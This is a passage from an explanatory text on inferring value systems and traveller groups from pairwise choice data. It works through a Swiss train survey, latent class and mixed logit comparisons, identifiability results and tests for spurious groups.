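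This is fairly encouraging for a shared grounding, because asking which of two trains is more comfortable is closer to the matching task than to the free descriptions. In both cases, the respondent is given the options. But recognising that two things serve a value is easier than agreeing on which serves it better. Two travellers may both connect quiet and legroom with comfort and still disagree about whether a quiet, cramped train is more comfortable than a noisy, spacious one.

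People who agree on an abstract value can also hold opposite views about a particular case. Hanel and colleagues cite earlier research in which people in Turkey valued equality as much as other Europeans did but endorsed gender equality less strongly. Valuing equality was associated slightly negatively with endorsing gender equality in Turkey, but positively in most other European countries. A model that assumed one meaning of "equality" would lead to misinterpretations of people's choices about policies on men and women.

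Value questionnaires raise the same issue, which psychologists study as **measurement invariance**. One requirement is that the questions relate to the underlying value in the same way in every group. A stricter one is that people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answers on average, regardless of group. Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008) tested Schwartz's values in 20 countries of the European Social Survey and found support for the first requirement but not the second. The questions seem to measure similar ideas in these countries, but equal scores in two countries don't necessarily mean equal priorities.

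### Signs that people mean different things

In data on value judgements, a difference in meaning lowers coherence, the average share of people's judgements that the grounding matches, but the overall figure can stay high. Suppose 85 of 100 travellers judge comfort by the number of changes and the other 15 by waiting time, and the two standards disagree on half the pairs in the study. A grounding that fits the majority has a coherence of 0.925 on comfort. If everybody agrees about time and cost, the average over the three values is 0.975. Yet the grounding predicts the comfort judgements of those 15 people no better than chance.

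Researchers should therefore report coherence for each person on each value and look closely at the lowest figures. Careless answers also lower coherence, but they tend to be scattered, and someone who answers carelessly may contradict herself when the same pair comes up again. People who share a different meaning of the value will give stable answers and depart from the grounding on the same pairs as one another. The best check is to fit a second grounding to some of their answers and see whether it predicts the rest.

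A researcher who suspects in advance that two groups differ, such as speakers of two languages, can run a similar check by fitting a grounding to one group's judgements and testing it on new people from both. If coherence is 0.95 for the first group and 0.80 for the second, the groups probably understand the value differently, provided the second group's answers are just as consistent.

Low coherence can also come from training, because the learned meanings shift towards whatever best predicts people's choices. The 2025 method counters this by increasing the penalty for errors about a value whenever its coherence falls below the best level reached so far. When Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues removed that mechanism in a test on the Swiss data, coherence for time dropped to 0.64. The labels came from a rule, so disagreement between travellers could not have caused the drop. Fitting the grounding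 to the value judgements alone shows how much of the misfit remains when choices don't influence the learned meanings.

If nobody notices a difference in meaning, the program will treat it as a difference in priorities. For example, a traveller might take comfort to mean spending as little time on a train as possible. Her comfort scores for the three trains are then the same as their time scores: 3 for the express, 1 for the direct train and 0 for the regional. With weights of 0.2 for time, 0.2 for cost and 0.6 for comfort, her totals are 2.4, 1.0 and 0.6. She ranks the trains just as the hurried travellers do, so the program puts her in their group and reports that she gives comfort little weight. The clusters can look convincing even though part of the difference between them is in what people mean by comfort.

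### What to do when the meaning is not shared

One remedy is to choose a narrower domain or more specific values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that "fairness" can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work, while some values in medicine have more settled meanings. A study could replace "comfort" with "few changes" and "short waits", which leave less room for disagreement. But each new label requires more questions, and specific values are more likely to rise and fall together, as fuel use and travel time did in the road simulation.

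A study can also drop the disputed value. The remaining weights are then comparable across people, but the dropped value will still influence their choices. If the model leaves out comfort, the program may attribute a preference for the direct train to a mix of time and cost. Dropping a value works best when it has little effect on people's choices.

The remaining option is to learn a separate grounding for each group that shares an understanding of the values. The groups' weights are then no longer comparable, but researchers can still compare how the groups rank the same trains overall, since that doesn't require the value names to mean the same thing to each group. Each grounding also has to be learned from fewer people's answers. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mention meanings that vary from person to person as a topic for future work.

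The next step is to find groups that share an understanding, which may cut across groups with the same priorities. The sociologist Amir Goldberg developed **relational class analysis** for this purpose in 2011, using American survey data on musical taste. Someone who loves opera and hates country music and someone with the opposite taste may both organise music from highbrow to lowbrow. Goldberg's method puts them in the same class. It compares the pattern of differences among one person's answers with the pattern among another's, and counts a mirror image as a match. It then builds a network from the stronger matches and divides the network into classes.

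A later variant by Andrei Boutyline uses the correlation between two people's answers and ignores its sign. Suppose one traveller rates a quiet coach, a reading lamp, a bar and live music at 5, 5, 1 and 1, and another rates them at 1, 1, 5 and 5. Their correlation is −1, so the method treats them as a perfect match, since both distinguish calm services from lively ones. A third traveller, who rates them at 5, 1, 5 and 1, has a correlation of 0 with each of the others and seems to divide the services in some other way. Ordinary clustering would instead place the first two travellers furthest apart.

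This approach suits ratings of what people like, but not judgements about what promotes a value. If two travellers always give opposite answers about which train is more comfortable, they disagree about comfort, and treating them as a match would hide the disagreement the study is meant to detect. The method also needs people to answer the same questions, whereas the Swiss travellers each saw different trips. Where the data allow, researchers could use it to propose classes and then learn a grounding and a set of value systems within each one. They would still have to ask the members of each class which trains they find comfortable, because people can organise their tastes in the same way without meaning the same thing by "comfortable".

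## A worked case with 388 Swiss train travellers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their 2025 method on a survey in which 388 people chose between train routes. The survey comes from Vrtic and Axhausen's study of tilting trains in Switzerland, and the data are available through Apollo, a software package for analysing choices. Transport researchers have therefore fitted their own models to the same data, which provides an independent check on the groups the method found.

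### The survey and the value labels

Each traveller made nine choices between two hypothetical routes, 3,492 in all. Four attributes described each route: travel time, fare, number of changes and headway, which is the interval between trains. Apollo's data dictionary gives travel times from 2 to 389 minutes, averaging about 52, and fares from 1 to 268 Swiss francs, averaging about 20. Headways ran from 15 to 60 minutes, and no route had more than two changes.

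The survey also recorded household income, whether a car was available, and whether the trip was for commuting, shopping, business or leisure. The program formed the groups without this information, and the researchers used it afterwards to interpret them.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assumed that three values guided the travellers' choices (time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort). Nobody had asked the travellers about their values, so the researchers derived the value judgements by rule. The quicker route was better on time and the cheaper one on cost. A route was more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter headway. The 28% of pairs in which these two attributes conflicted received no comfort label.

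Counting headway as comfort is debatable. A traveller who avoids hourly trains may want to spend less time waiting. If the researchers had counted headway as time efficiency instead, the same choices could have given comfort a smaller weight and time efficiency a larger one.

### One group and three groups

With everybody in one group, representativeness was 0.807, so a single value system predicted about 7.3 of each person's nine choices. With three groups, it rose to 0.845, or about 7.6 choices. The two extra groups added about one correct prediction for every three travellers. Coherence was 1 in both cases. The table shows results for the three groups, averaged over ten runs with different random starts.

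| Group | Travellers | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.865 |
| Time | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.797 |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.816 |

Nearly all the improvement over the single value system was among the travellers who fit it worst, or who fit it best once the others were grouped separately. The time group is also the least stable of the three, since its weight on time had a standard deviation of 0.16 across runs.

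Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues had to choose the number of groups themselves. They tried limits of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 12, and the program always used as many groups as they allowed. Their adapted Dunn index, the ratio of conciseness to the share of choices predicted wrongly, was best at two groups. They chose three anyway, because two groups reached a representativeness of only 0.815, barely better than one group did.

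That judgement is reasonable, but they made it after seeing the results, and it went against the score they had designed. The score from their 2026 paper might have supported their choice. Calculated from the averages, it is 0.108 for three groups, and two groups could match that only with a conciseness above about 0.7. But it might have been highest for four or more groups, since representativeness kept rising with the limit.

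Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also give two figures for how distinct the three groups are. They report a conciseness of 0.429 in their results table, but in the text they put the disagreement between the value systems at 46.1%. The table's figure is safer to use because dividing it by the 15.5% of choices predicted wrongly gives 2.77, which matches the index in the same table.

### Trip purposes

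Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues found that business travellers were overrepresented in the time group by 143% and shoppers in the cost group by 92%. They concluded that business travellers typically put time first, while shoppers prefer cheaper options. The pattern is less clear when the reported shares are converted into approximate numbers of people.

| Trip purpose | Comfort group | Time group | Cost group |
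|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 16 | 20 | 1 |
| Shopping | 24 | 3 | 6 |
| Commuting | 81 | 22 | 8 |
| Leisure | 144 | 43 | 23 |

The time group has 20 business travellers, but we would expect only about 8 if trip purpose were unrelated to group. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times, so the link between business trips and time looks real. Still, nearly half of the business travellers are in other groups, and more than three quarters of the time group were not travelling on business.

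The evidence on shoppers is much weaker. The cost group has about 6 shoppers where we would expect 3, and chance would produce 6 or more about 8% of the time. With four purposes and three groups to compare, one such result is not surprising. About three quarters of the shoppers are in the comfort group, so "shoppers prefer cheaper options" does not describe most of them.

The cost group also had 9% less household income and fewer cars than average. Incomes in the sample range from 10,000 to 167,500 francs a year (the 2025 paper gives them in dollars), so an average over 38 people can easily be off by several thousand francs.

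The business result may reflect the trip more than the traveller. Employers often pay the fare on business trips, and the same person might choose the cheaper route at the weekend. The survey recorded one purpose per person, so its data cannot separate a person's lasting value system from their priorities on a particular journey.

### What the comfort weight contains

With a single group, comfort had a weight of 0.99. With three groups, two thirds of the travellers were in a group that gave comfort a weight of 0.92. These weights do not show that most Swiss train travellers care about little except comfort.

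The network that scored comfort received all four attributes, so it could use travel time and fare to rank the 28% of pairs without a comfort label. If travellers tended to take the cheaper route in those pairs, the network could score that route as more comfortable without reducing coherence.

This freedom could explain only part of the single value system's overall accuracy of 0.807. Even if the system, which ranked routes almost entirely by comfort, predicted every choice correctly in the unlabelled 28% of pairs, it had to be right in about 73% of the labelled ones. If it did no better than chance in the unlabelled pairs, it was right in about 93% of the labelled ones. Either way, travellers chose the route with fewer changes and a shorter headway in most labelled pairs. Some of these routes may also have been quicker or cheaper.

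Rerunning the experiment with only headway and changes as inputs to the comfort network would remove the doubt, because the comfort score could not then respond to the fare or the travel time. Any drop in representativeness, or shift of weight towards time and cost, would show how much the original comfort score had depended on those two inputs.

### Removing parts of the method

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes. In one, they dropped the multipliers, which raise the penalty for misjudging a value when coherence falls. In another, they learned the grounding first and the weights second. In the last, they fitted a single reward model to the choices and ignored the values.

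| Version | Groups | Representativeness | Coherence (time, cost, comfort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 0.807 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Full method | 3 | 0.845 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Grounding first, weights second | 1 | 0.750 | 1, 1, 1 |
| No multipliers | 1 | 0.895 | 0.64, 0.90, 0.95 |
| No multipliers | 3 | 0.864 | 0.92, 0.79, 0.90 |
| No values | 1 | 0.964 | All around 0.5 or lower |

The number of groups mattered less than how freely the program could set the values' meanings. Learning the grounding together with the weights gained 0.057 over learning the grounding first, while adding two groups gained 0.038. Without the multipliers, the program predicted choices better with one group than the full method did with three, but only by giving the values partly false meanings.

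Without multipliers, three groups did worse than one in the table, even though three groups can always match one by giving every group the same weights. The search probably stopped before reaching the best solution. In the main experiments, the single-group model had 5,000 training steps, while the searches with several groups compared different candidate groupings and trained each one for at most about 1,000 steps. The 0.845 may therefore understate how well three groups can fit these data.

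The groups also changed when the multipliers were removed. The largest, with 166 travellers, split its weight evenly between cost and comfort. A second group of 149 put 0.88 on comfort, and a third of 73 put 0.98 on cost. No group gave time more than 0.12. Coherence is lower in this version, which makes the labels less trustworthy, so these results do not refute the original groups. But they show that finding a time group depended on how strictly the program enforced the meanings.

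### A shared utility or memorised choices

The 0.964 reached without values could mean that the travellers share a scoring function, or utility, more complex than a weighted sum, or that the network memorised many of their choices. The paper describes no test on choices outside the training data, so the figure alone does not show which explanation is right.

A single function could fit these travellers even if their priorities conflict, because each traveller compared different trips. The high figure therefore does not show that they share a utility. Suppose one traveller always takes the faster route and was asked about trips of around 40 minutes, while another always takes the cheaper route and was asked about trips of around 90 minutes. A flexible function, such as the network, can use trip length to distinguish them, favouring speed near 40 minutes and low fares near 90. It then predicts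 both people's choices correctly, although neither person's priorities depend on the length of the trip.

*Thresholds in choice behaviour and the size of travel time savings* (2014) also provides some independent support for a non-linear utility. It analysed about 1,600 choices by roughly 180 Swiss rail commuters, using the same four attributes. In its models, the value that people placed on saving time increased with the length of the trip, which a fixed trade-off between minutes and francs could not represent. But such an effect is smooth and fairly simple, so it seems unlikely to account for the whole rise from 0.807 to 0.964.

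A test on new data could show whether the model has learned a shared utility or memorised choices. Researchers could fit it to 300 of the travellers and predict the choices of the other 88. A shared utility should still give an accuracy well above 0.8, while memorised choices would help little. They could also hold back one choice from each person. If the model predicted those well but did badly on new people, it would have learned to recognise individuals by their trips. The data are public, and *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) already applies neural networks to them, so the test would take little work. Until somebody runs it, memorisation is the safer explanation for much of the gap.

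### Latent class models of the same choices

Transport researchers have long sorted travellers into groups with **latent class choice models**. These resemble the latent class analysis that Magun and colleagues used on survey answers, but each class has its own set of coefficients for predicting choices. A coefficient states how much one more minute, franc or change lowers the score of a route. Within a class, the difference between two routes' scores determines the probability of each choice, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The probability of traveller $n$'s nine choices is then

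$$P_n=\sum_{c}\pi_c\prod_{t=1}^{9}P(y_{nt}\mid\beta_c)$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of travellers in class $c$, $\beta_c$ is its set of coefficients and $y_{nt}$ is the traveller's choice on question $t$. The model multiplies the probabilities of the nine choices within each class before averaging over the classes, because it assumes that a person stays in one class throughout. Unlike the 2025 method, it gives each person a probability of belonging to each class and has no layer of values between the attributes and the choices.

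Apollo's *LC no covariates output* (2025) reports a two-class model of the 388 travellers. The last three rows of the table follow from its coefficients.

| | First class (51%) | Second class (49%) |
|---|---|---|
| One minute of travel | −0.216 | −0.038 |
| One franc | −0.793 | −0.051 |
| One minute of headway | −0.055 | −0.035 |
| One change | −2.774 | −0.627 |
| Value of saving an hour | 16 francs | 44 francs |
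| Value of avoiding a change | 3.50 francs | 12.30 francs |
| Extra travel time worth accepting to avoid a change | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

Suppose one route is ten minutes faster than another but costs five francs more, and they are otherwise the same. The first class takes the faster route with a probability of about 0.14, and the second with a probability of about 0.53. The first class is clearly sensitive to cost. The second responds weakly to everything, so it is close to indifferent here and is not best described as a group of hurried travellers.

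These classes do not correspond to the comfort, time and cost groups. Both classes trade off all four attributes, while each of the 2025 groups gives at least 0.70 of its weight to one value. The 2025 training procedure rewards differences between groups, which may have pushed their weights apart. A flexible comfort score can also include some concern for time and cost. In both analyses, changes matter a great deal. People in both classes would accept well over ten extra minutes to avoid a change.

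The exact coefficients may depend on how the model is fitted. Choice Modelling Academy's *Latent class models* (2025), a set of teaching slides, fits two classes to the Swiss value of time study with the same four attributes. It also finds an almost even split, with one class much more sensitive to cost, but its coefficients imply that an hour is worth about 11 francs in one class and 46 in the other. The slides recommend trying several starting values, since the estimation can get stuck. The discrepancy could come from a different starting point or a different version of the data.

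Traveller characteristics explain little of the division. Apollo's *LC with covariates output* (2025) uses commuting and car availability to predict class membership. People with a car were somewhat less likely to be in the cost-sensitive class, which is consistent with the small number of people with a car in the 2025 cost group. But the model's fit improved too little to justify the two extra parameters. The model did not include business or shopping trips, so it does not test the pattern for business travellers.

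### Groups compared with continuous variation

The same software can fit models in which people vary without forming classes. In a **mixed logit** model, each traveller has their own coefficients, drawn from a continuous distribution whose shape the software estimates. The table compares models by log-likelihood and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Log-likelihood is higher (closer to zero) when a model assigns a higher probability to the actual choices. BIC adds a penalty for each parameter, and lower values are better.

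| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision process for everybody | 6 | −1,621 | 3,291 |
| Two classes | 10 | −1,562 | 3,206 |
| Two classes, with commuting and car availability | 12 | −1,559 | 3,216 |
| Two levels of sensitivity for each attribute | 13 | −1,447 | 3,001 |
| Mixed logit, independent sensitivities | 8 | −1,446 | 2,957 |
| Mixed logit, correlated sensitivities | 14 | −1,407 | 2,928 |

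The first row comes from Apollo's *DFT route choice output* (2025), which uses decision field theory, a model of how a preference builds up as attention moves between attributes. A two-class model fits better than this single process, but the mixed logit in Apollo's *MMNL preference space output* (2025) fits far better than the two-class model and has fewer parameters. These travellers differ from one another, but sorting them into two types describes their differences poorly.

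That does not rule out groups altogether. The table includes no model with three or more classes, and one model built from discrete types comes close to the simpler mixed logit. That model, reported in Apollo's *DM output* (2025), gives each attribute a high and a low level of sensitivity, which produces 16 combinations. The most common, with 18% of travellers, is highly sensitive to headway and changes but not to time or cost. This is recognisably a comfort type, though it is much smaller than the 2025 comfort group of 262 people. Only 4% are highly sensitive to time alone and 2% to cost alone. These shares depend on the model's assumption that sensitivity to one attribute is unrelated to sensitivity to another.

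Apollo's *MMNL preference space correlated output* (2025) drops that assumption and fits best. Its estimates imply a correlation of about 0.89 between sensitivity to time and sensitivity to cost (on a logarithmic scale), so people who respond strongly to a longer journey tend to respond strongly to a higher fare as well. This suggests that travellers differ more in how strongly they respond to differences of any kind than in whether they are hurried or thrifty. This may be because some answered more carefully or were considering shorter trips, on which a few minutes or francs matter more.

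Even after allowing for this, travellers' priorities vary a good deal. According to the same estimates, the median traveller would pay about 24 francs to save an hour, and about two thirds would pay between 10 and 62 francs. The model assumes a smooth distribution, so it cannot show whether that range has gaps. Value weights that sum to 1 are designed to capture differences in priorities. They leave out differences in overall strength, which may therefore partly appear in the weights as differences in priorities.

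The smallest of the 2025 groups gives cost a weight of 0.89, which could mean that its members never trade off the fare against anything else. *Allowing for heterogeneous decision rules in discrete choice models* (Hess, Stathopoulos and Daly, 2011) examined such behaviour among 1,676 Danish drivers who chose between trips that differed only in time and cost. About 14% always took the cheaper option and 6% always took the faster one. Some may have had extreme priorities, but others may have been bored, simplifying a tiring task, or never offered a large enough saving to change their minds.

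When Hess and colleagues gave these drivers separate classes with fixed rules, the estimated standard deviation of the value of time among the remaining drivers fell from 3.0 times the mean to 1.8 times. A small number of people who never trade can therefore make a population look more varied than it is. For the Swiss data, researchers could count how many of the 38 people in the cost group took the cheaper route all nine times.

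A better fit to these travellers also does not guarantee better predictions for others. In two case studies, Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025), in *Flexibility without foresight*, found that the better fit of latent class and mixed logit models did not improve forecasts, except for further choices by people whose earlier choices were used to fit the model. This suggests that groups are most likely to help a route planner with travellers whose previous choices it has on record.

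## Checking the number of groups and whether they are real

In the Swiss study, the search used as many groups as the researchers allowed, up to twelve. In 2025 Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attributed this to the assignment step of expectation-maximization, which moves each person to the value system that best fits their choices, even if that makes the groups less distinct. A program like this will find groups in almost any data, including data from people with identical priorities. Finding groups is therefore no evidence that a society has them, and researchers need other ways to check.

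### Better fit by chance

Suppose a traveller compares nine pairs of trains, and two value systems predict different choices for four of them, close to the rate of disagreement between the Swiss groups. She has no preference on those four and answers at random. If the program chose a value system before seeing her answers, that system would match two of the four on average. But the program sees her answers first and picks the value system that matches more of them.

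| How her four answers divide between the value systems | Probability | Matches for the better one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 6/16 | 2 |
| 3 and 1 | 8/16 | 3 |
| 4 and 0 | 2/16 | 4 |

The better value system matches 2.75 answers on average. The extra 0.75 out of nine pairs raises representativeness by 8 percentage points, even though the data contain no real groups.

More groups would raise representativeness further. Four value systems with well-spread predictions would match 3.25 of the four answers on average, a gain of 14 points. Sixteen, one for each possible set of answers, would match all four, a gain of 22 points. The gains in a real study would be smaller, because weights on a shared grounding cannot produce every pattern of answers. Still, each added group gives everyone another chance to find a match by luck, and nobody has to join it if it fits worse.

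Chance also makes the groups look different. In the two-group example, members match their own value system on 69% of the disputed pairs and the other one on 31%. The program then refits each value system to its members' answers, which widens the gap.

Chance adds the most when people answer at random. If everyone follows the same value system and answers 80% of the disputed pairs in line with it, picking the better-fitting system for each person afterwards adds only 0.6 points. At 65%, it adds about 3 points. The three Swiss groups gained 3.8 points over a single group, so chance could explain much of that gain or very little, depending on how consistently the travellers chose.

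### People in the wrong group

Even when a society has groups, the program will put some people in the wrong one. Suppose there are two groups, and each person answers four pairs on which the two value systems disagree, matching their true group on each pair 85% of the time. The program misplaces someone if three or four of their answers match the other group, which has a probability of 0.012. A two-two tie has a probability of 0.098 and leads to the wrong group half the time. Together, these put about 6% of people in the wrong group.

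| Informative pairs per person | Misplaced if 85% of answers fit the true group | Misplaced if 70% fit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 30% |
| 4 | 6.1% | 21.6% |
| 6 | 2.7% | 16.3% |
| 8 | 1.2% | 12.6% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 9.9% |

Three pairs give the same error rate as four, because a fourth answer can turn a two-one majority into a tie but cannot reverse it. Pairs on which the groups agree do not help. A researcher can use a small pilot study to find pairs that divide the likely groups. Conciseness should then be measured on other pairs, because pairs chosen for disagreement will make any groups look far apart.

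A 6% error rate does most harm to small groups. In a society with groups of 360 and 40 people, about 22 members of the large group are wrongly placed in the small one, while only two or three members of the small group are placed in the large one. Outsiders then make up 37% of the small group and pull its weights towards those of the majority. The 2025 method assigns people by fit alone. Textbook expectation-maximization also takes the size of each group into account, so it would resolve ties in favour of the large group and cut the outsiders' share to about 11%.

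### What anonymous answers can identify

More data reduces both kinds of error, but even unlimited data would leave some ambiguities. A model is **identifiable** if different parameters always give different probabilities for the data. Suppose half of a population scores the express 1 and the regional train 0, while the other half does the reverse. The two halves choose the express with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, so anonymous answers split evenly. They would also split evenly if both halves felt twice as strongly, or if everyone were indifferent. Such opposing preferences could easily occur in practice, because quick trains are often expensive, and hurried and thrifty travellers may have nearly opposite rankings.

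With more trains, comparing the number of percentages with the number of unknowns can show that the task is impossible. For $n$ trains, anonymous comparisons give $n(n-1)/2$ percentages, one for each pair. Two Bradley-Terry groups have $2n-1$ unknowns: $n-1$ scores for each group, since only differences between scores matter, and the share of people in one of the groups. Four trains give 6 percentages for 7 unknowns, so they cannot determine the groups. Five trains give 10 percentages for 9 unknowns, so this count no longer rules the task out.

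Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, proved that five options are indeed enough for two groups, apart from exceptional cases such as the mirror images above. These exceptions take up zero volume in the space of possible parameters, so the model is called **generically identifiable**. However, the proof assumes that we know every percentage exactly. A real population may be close to an exception, and a study would then need a huge number of answers to tell the possibilities apart.

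Rankings carry more information than single comparisons. The **Plackett-Luce model** extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by treating each one as a series of choices, in which the person picks a favourite from all the options, then a favourite from the rest, and so on. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) proves that $k$ groups are not identifiable from rankings of $2k-1$ or fewer options. Three trains are therefore too few to identify two groups, even if everybody ranks all three, but four are enough. "Not identifiable" means that some sets of groups, though not necessarily all, have an exact double. Apart from exceptional cases, two groups can be identified from rankings of six options, six groups from rankings of eight, and 24 groups from rankings of ten.

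Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with an Irish election, for which an earlier study had fitted four voting blocs to rankings of five candidates. Four groups need at least eight options to be strictly identifiable, and even the weaker generic result requires at least six. A completely different set of blocs might therefore fit the votes equally well.

But people do not have to rank everything. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, showed that two groups are identifiable if people rank four options, or if they pick one favourite from sets of two, three and four. According to Zhang and colleagues, Chierichetti and colleagues (2018) had studied two groups of equal size using choices from pairs and triples. *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020) showed that groups of any relative size are identifiable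 except in a negligible set of cases, but left open the cases of unknown sizes and more than two groups. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Chidambaram and colleagues argue that pairwise comparisons alone can be insufficient when unobserved groups have systematically different preferences, which is a reason to collect richer answers. Offering travellers three or four trains at a time is therefore a fairly simple way to make groups easier to identify.

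### How many answers each person must give

Most of these results assume that nobody recorded who gave which answer. A study of value systems normally records this, which helps a lot, but one or two answers per person may still be too few. The table compares two populations choosing between the express and the regional train, with each person answering the same question up to three times.

| Population | Express once | Express twice out of two | Express three times out of three |
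|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter choose the express 95% of the time, the rest 35% | 50% | 31.8% | 24.7% |
| A quarter choose the express 5% of the time, the rest 65% | 50% | 31.8% | 20.6% |

With one or two answers per person, the populations look exactly the same, and only a third answer separates them. Yet if we convert the probabilities into Bradley-Terry scores, the express is ahead by 0.27 on average in the first population and behind by 0.27 in the second.

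*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) proves a general version of this. If $p$ is a person's probability of choosing one option over another, $d$ answers per person cannot distinguish two populations with the same averages of $p$, $p^2$ and so on up to $p^d$. The paper's goal is to rank options by average score, not to recover groups. To do this, the number of repeats must grow with the logarithm of one over the gap between the options' average scores, so halving the gap adds only a fixed number of repeats. Simply averaging per-person estimates can require four times as many repeats, because capping the estimates at the largest possible score biases the average.

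Few people will answer the same question ten times, so one of Aiyer and Shao's methods varies the number of repeats at random. Most people answer once or twice, and a few answer many times. In their simulations, the method used between 1 and 2.24 answers per person on average. Real data often have too few repeats for such methods. Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in its January 2024 data, an average of fewer than three each. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that when people's preferences differ and answers aren't linked to the people who gave them, even the average score can't be learned.

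Counting unknowns again gives the minimum number of answers needed per person to recover the groups. On a single pair, $L$ groups have $L$ probabilities and $L-1$ free shares, or $2L-1$ unknowns, while asking each person $d$ times supplies $d$ independent percentages. Two groups therefore need at least three answers per person, and three groups need at least five. Nine answers about nine different pairs can also work, because the value weights connect the pairs, but the result then depends on the weighted sum being the right model. People may remember their earlier answers when a question is repeated, so asking about nearly identical trains is a reasonable compromise.

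Forced choices create another ambiguity, because indifferent travellers still have to pick a train. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) models indifference as a hidden third response that the survey converts into one of the two options. Anonymous two-way answers are not enough to distinguish indifference from lasting differences between people, but allowing abstentions can help. The value system methods have a label for indifference, but the Swiss survey asked travellers to pick one of two routes.

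### Weights and the scale of the scores

A program can put everyone in the right group and still report weights that mislead. Suppose a group gives time and cost weights of 1/2 each. If we double the time scores and change the weights to 1/3 and 2/3, the total becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\,(2A_{time})+\tfrac{2}{3}\,A_{cost}=\tfrac{4}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}A_{time}+\tfrac{1}{2}A_{cost}\right)$$

Every total is 4/3 of what it was, so the group ranks all trains as before. If we also multiply every score by 3/4, even the Bradley-Terry probabilities stay the same. Yet one report would say that the group cares equally about time and cost, and the other that it cares twice as much about cost. In general, multiplying the scores for value $i$ by $c_i$ changes the weights to

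$$w_i'=\frac{w_i/c_i}{\sum_j w_j/c_j}$$

Doubling the time scores would turn weights of 0.55 for time and 0.45 for cost into 0.38 and 0.62, so a "time group" could become a "cost group" without any member's preferences changing. No amount of data on choices can show which weights are right, because both sets predict the same choices.

Judgements about the values can fix the scale of the scores if people sometimes disagree, for example about which train is more comfortable, because the Bradley-Terry model links the size of a score gap to how often people disagree. But if the labels come from a rule and never conflict, as in the Swiss study, larger scores always fit them better, and the scale depends partly on when training stops. In 2026, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues kept the scores for single steps between −1 and 1 in one simulation, but allowed them to range from −100 to 100 in the other.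 Even a tight limit does not fix the scale, since a network may use the whole range for time and a tenth of it for comfort.

The scale can also vary between runs, so averaging a group's weights over ten runs, as the 2025 paper does, may mix ten different scales. Some of the reported variation in the weights could come from differences in scale rather than from changes in membership.

Comparisons between groups are safer because all groups share one grounding. The hurried travellers weight time and cost 3 to 1, and the thrifty ones 1 to 3. Doubling the time scores changes these ratios to 1.5 to 1 and 1 to 6. The hurried travellers' ratio is nine times the thrifty travellers' in both cases, so a study can report that figure whatever the scale.

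There are several ways to make the weights themselves meaningful:

- **Use a fixed range.** Rescale each value so that the worst option in a published list scores 0 and the best scores 1. A weight then states how much the group cares about going from worst to best. For the three trains, this changes the hurried travellers' weights from 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.64, 0.21 and 0.14, because the comfort scores span a smaller range. Adding one very expensive train to the list would raise the weight on cost.
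- **Use the typical difference.** Divide each value's scores by the standard deviation of the score differences across the pairs in the study. One extreme option then has less effect, but the weights still depend on which pairs the study used.
- **Report trade-offs.** A statement such as "this group would pay 20 francs to save an hour" needs no scale. When a neural network produces the scores, the trade-off can change from trip to trip, so the study should give it for several typical trips.

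### A procedure for testing the groups

Researchers should decide how they will choose the number of groups before they see the results. They should also consider the possibility that there is only one group. The table shows what to expect from the main tests in three kinds of society, given enough data.

| Test result | Everyone has the same priorities | Priorities vary smoothly | Separate groups |
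|---|---|---|---|
| More groups predict held-out choices better | No | Yes | Yes |
| The gain exceeds that in a simulated society of identical people | No | Yes | Yes |
| The gain exceeds that in a simulated society with smooth variation | No | No | Yes, if the groups are far apart |
| Different runs put the same people together | Sometimes | Often | Usually |
| An information criterion prefers several groups | No | Yes | Yes |
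| Groups differ in traits not used in fitting | No | Possibly | Possibly |

**Held-out choices** are answers that the program does not see during fitting. With nine choices per person, researchers could fit the models to seven and test them on the other two, which would give 776 test choices for 388 people. Chance matches would not carry over to new pairs, so the gain of 8 points from random answers would disappear. If the one-group and several-group models disagreed on a fifth of the test choices, the difference in their accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. Repeating the test with different choices held out would make the estimate more precise.

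Holding out whole people also tests whether the value systems describe newcomers. The program needs some of a newcomer's answers to choose her group, so the test must use her other answers. Using the same answers for both would bring back the chance gain.

An algorithm can predict held-out choices well even when it finds the wrong number of groups. In their 2026 paper, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues held out half of each simulated agent's comparisons. In one simulation with 14 true value systems, their newer algorithm found only four to six groups, although it could have used 15. It still matched 91% of the held-out comparisons. The test shows how many groups are useful for prediction with the available data, which can be far fewer than exist.

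**A simulated society without groups** shows how large a gain the whole procedure produces by chance. It takes four steps:

1. Fit a single value system to everybody.
2. For each pair that a person saw, draw a new answer using the probability from that fit.
3. Run the full search on the simulated answers, with one group and with several, and record the gain in representativeness.
4. Repeat this many times and compare the gains with the real one.

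If the real gain is larger than all the gains from 19 simulated societies, a society of identical people would produce such a result only one time in twenty. In the 2025 study, a run on a laptop took about 1.6 hours with one group and 1.4 hours with two, so running each of the 19 societies once with one group and once with two would take two to three days.

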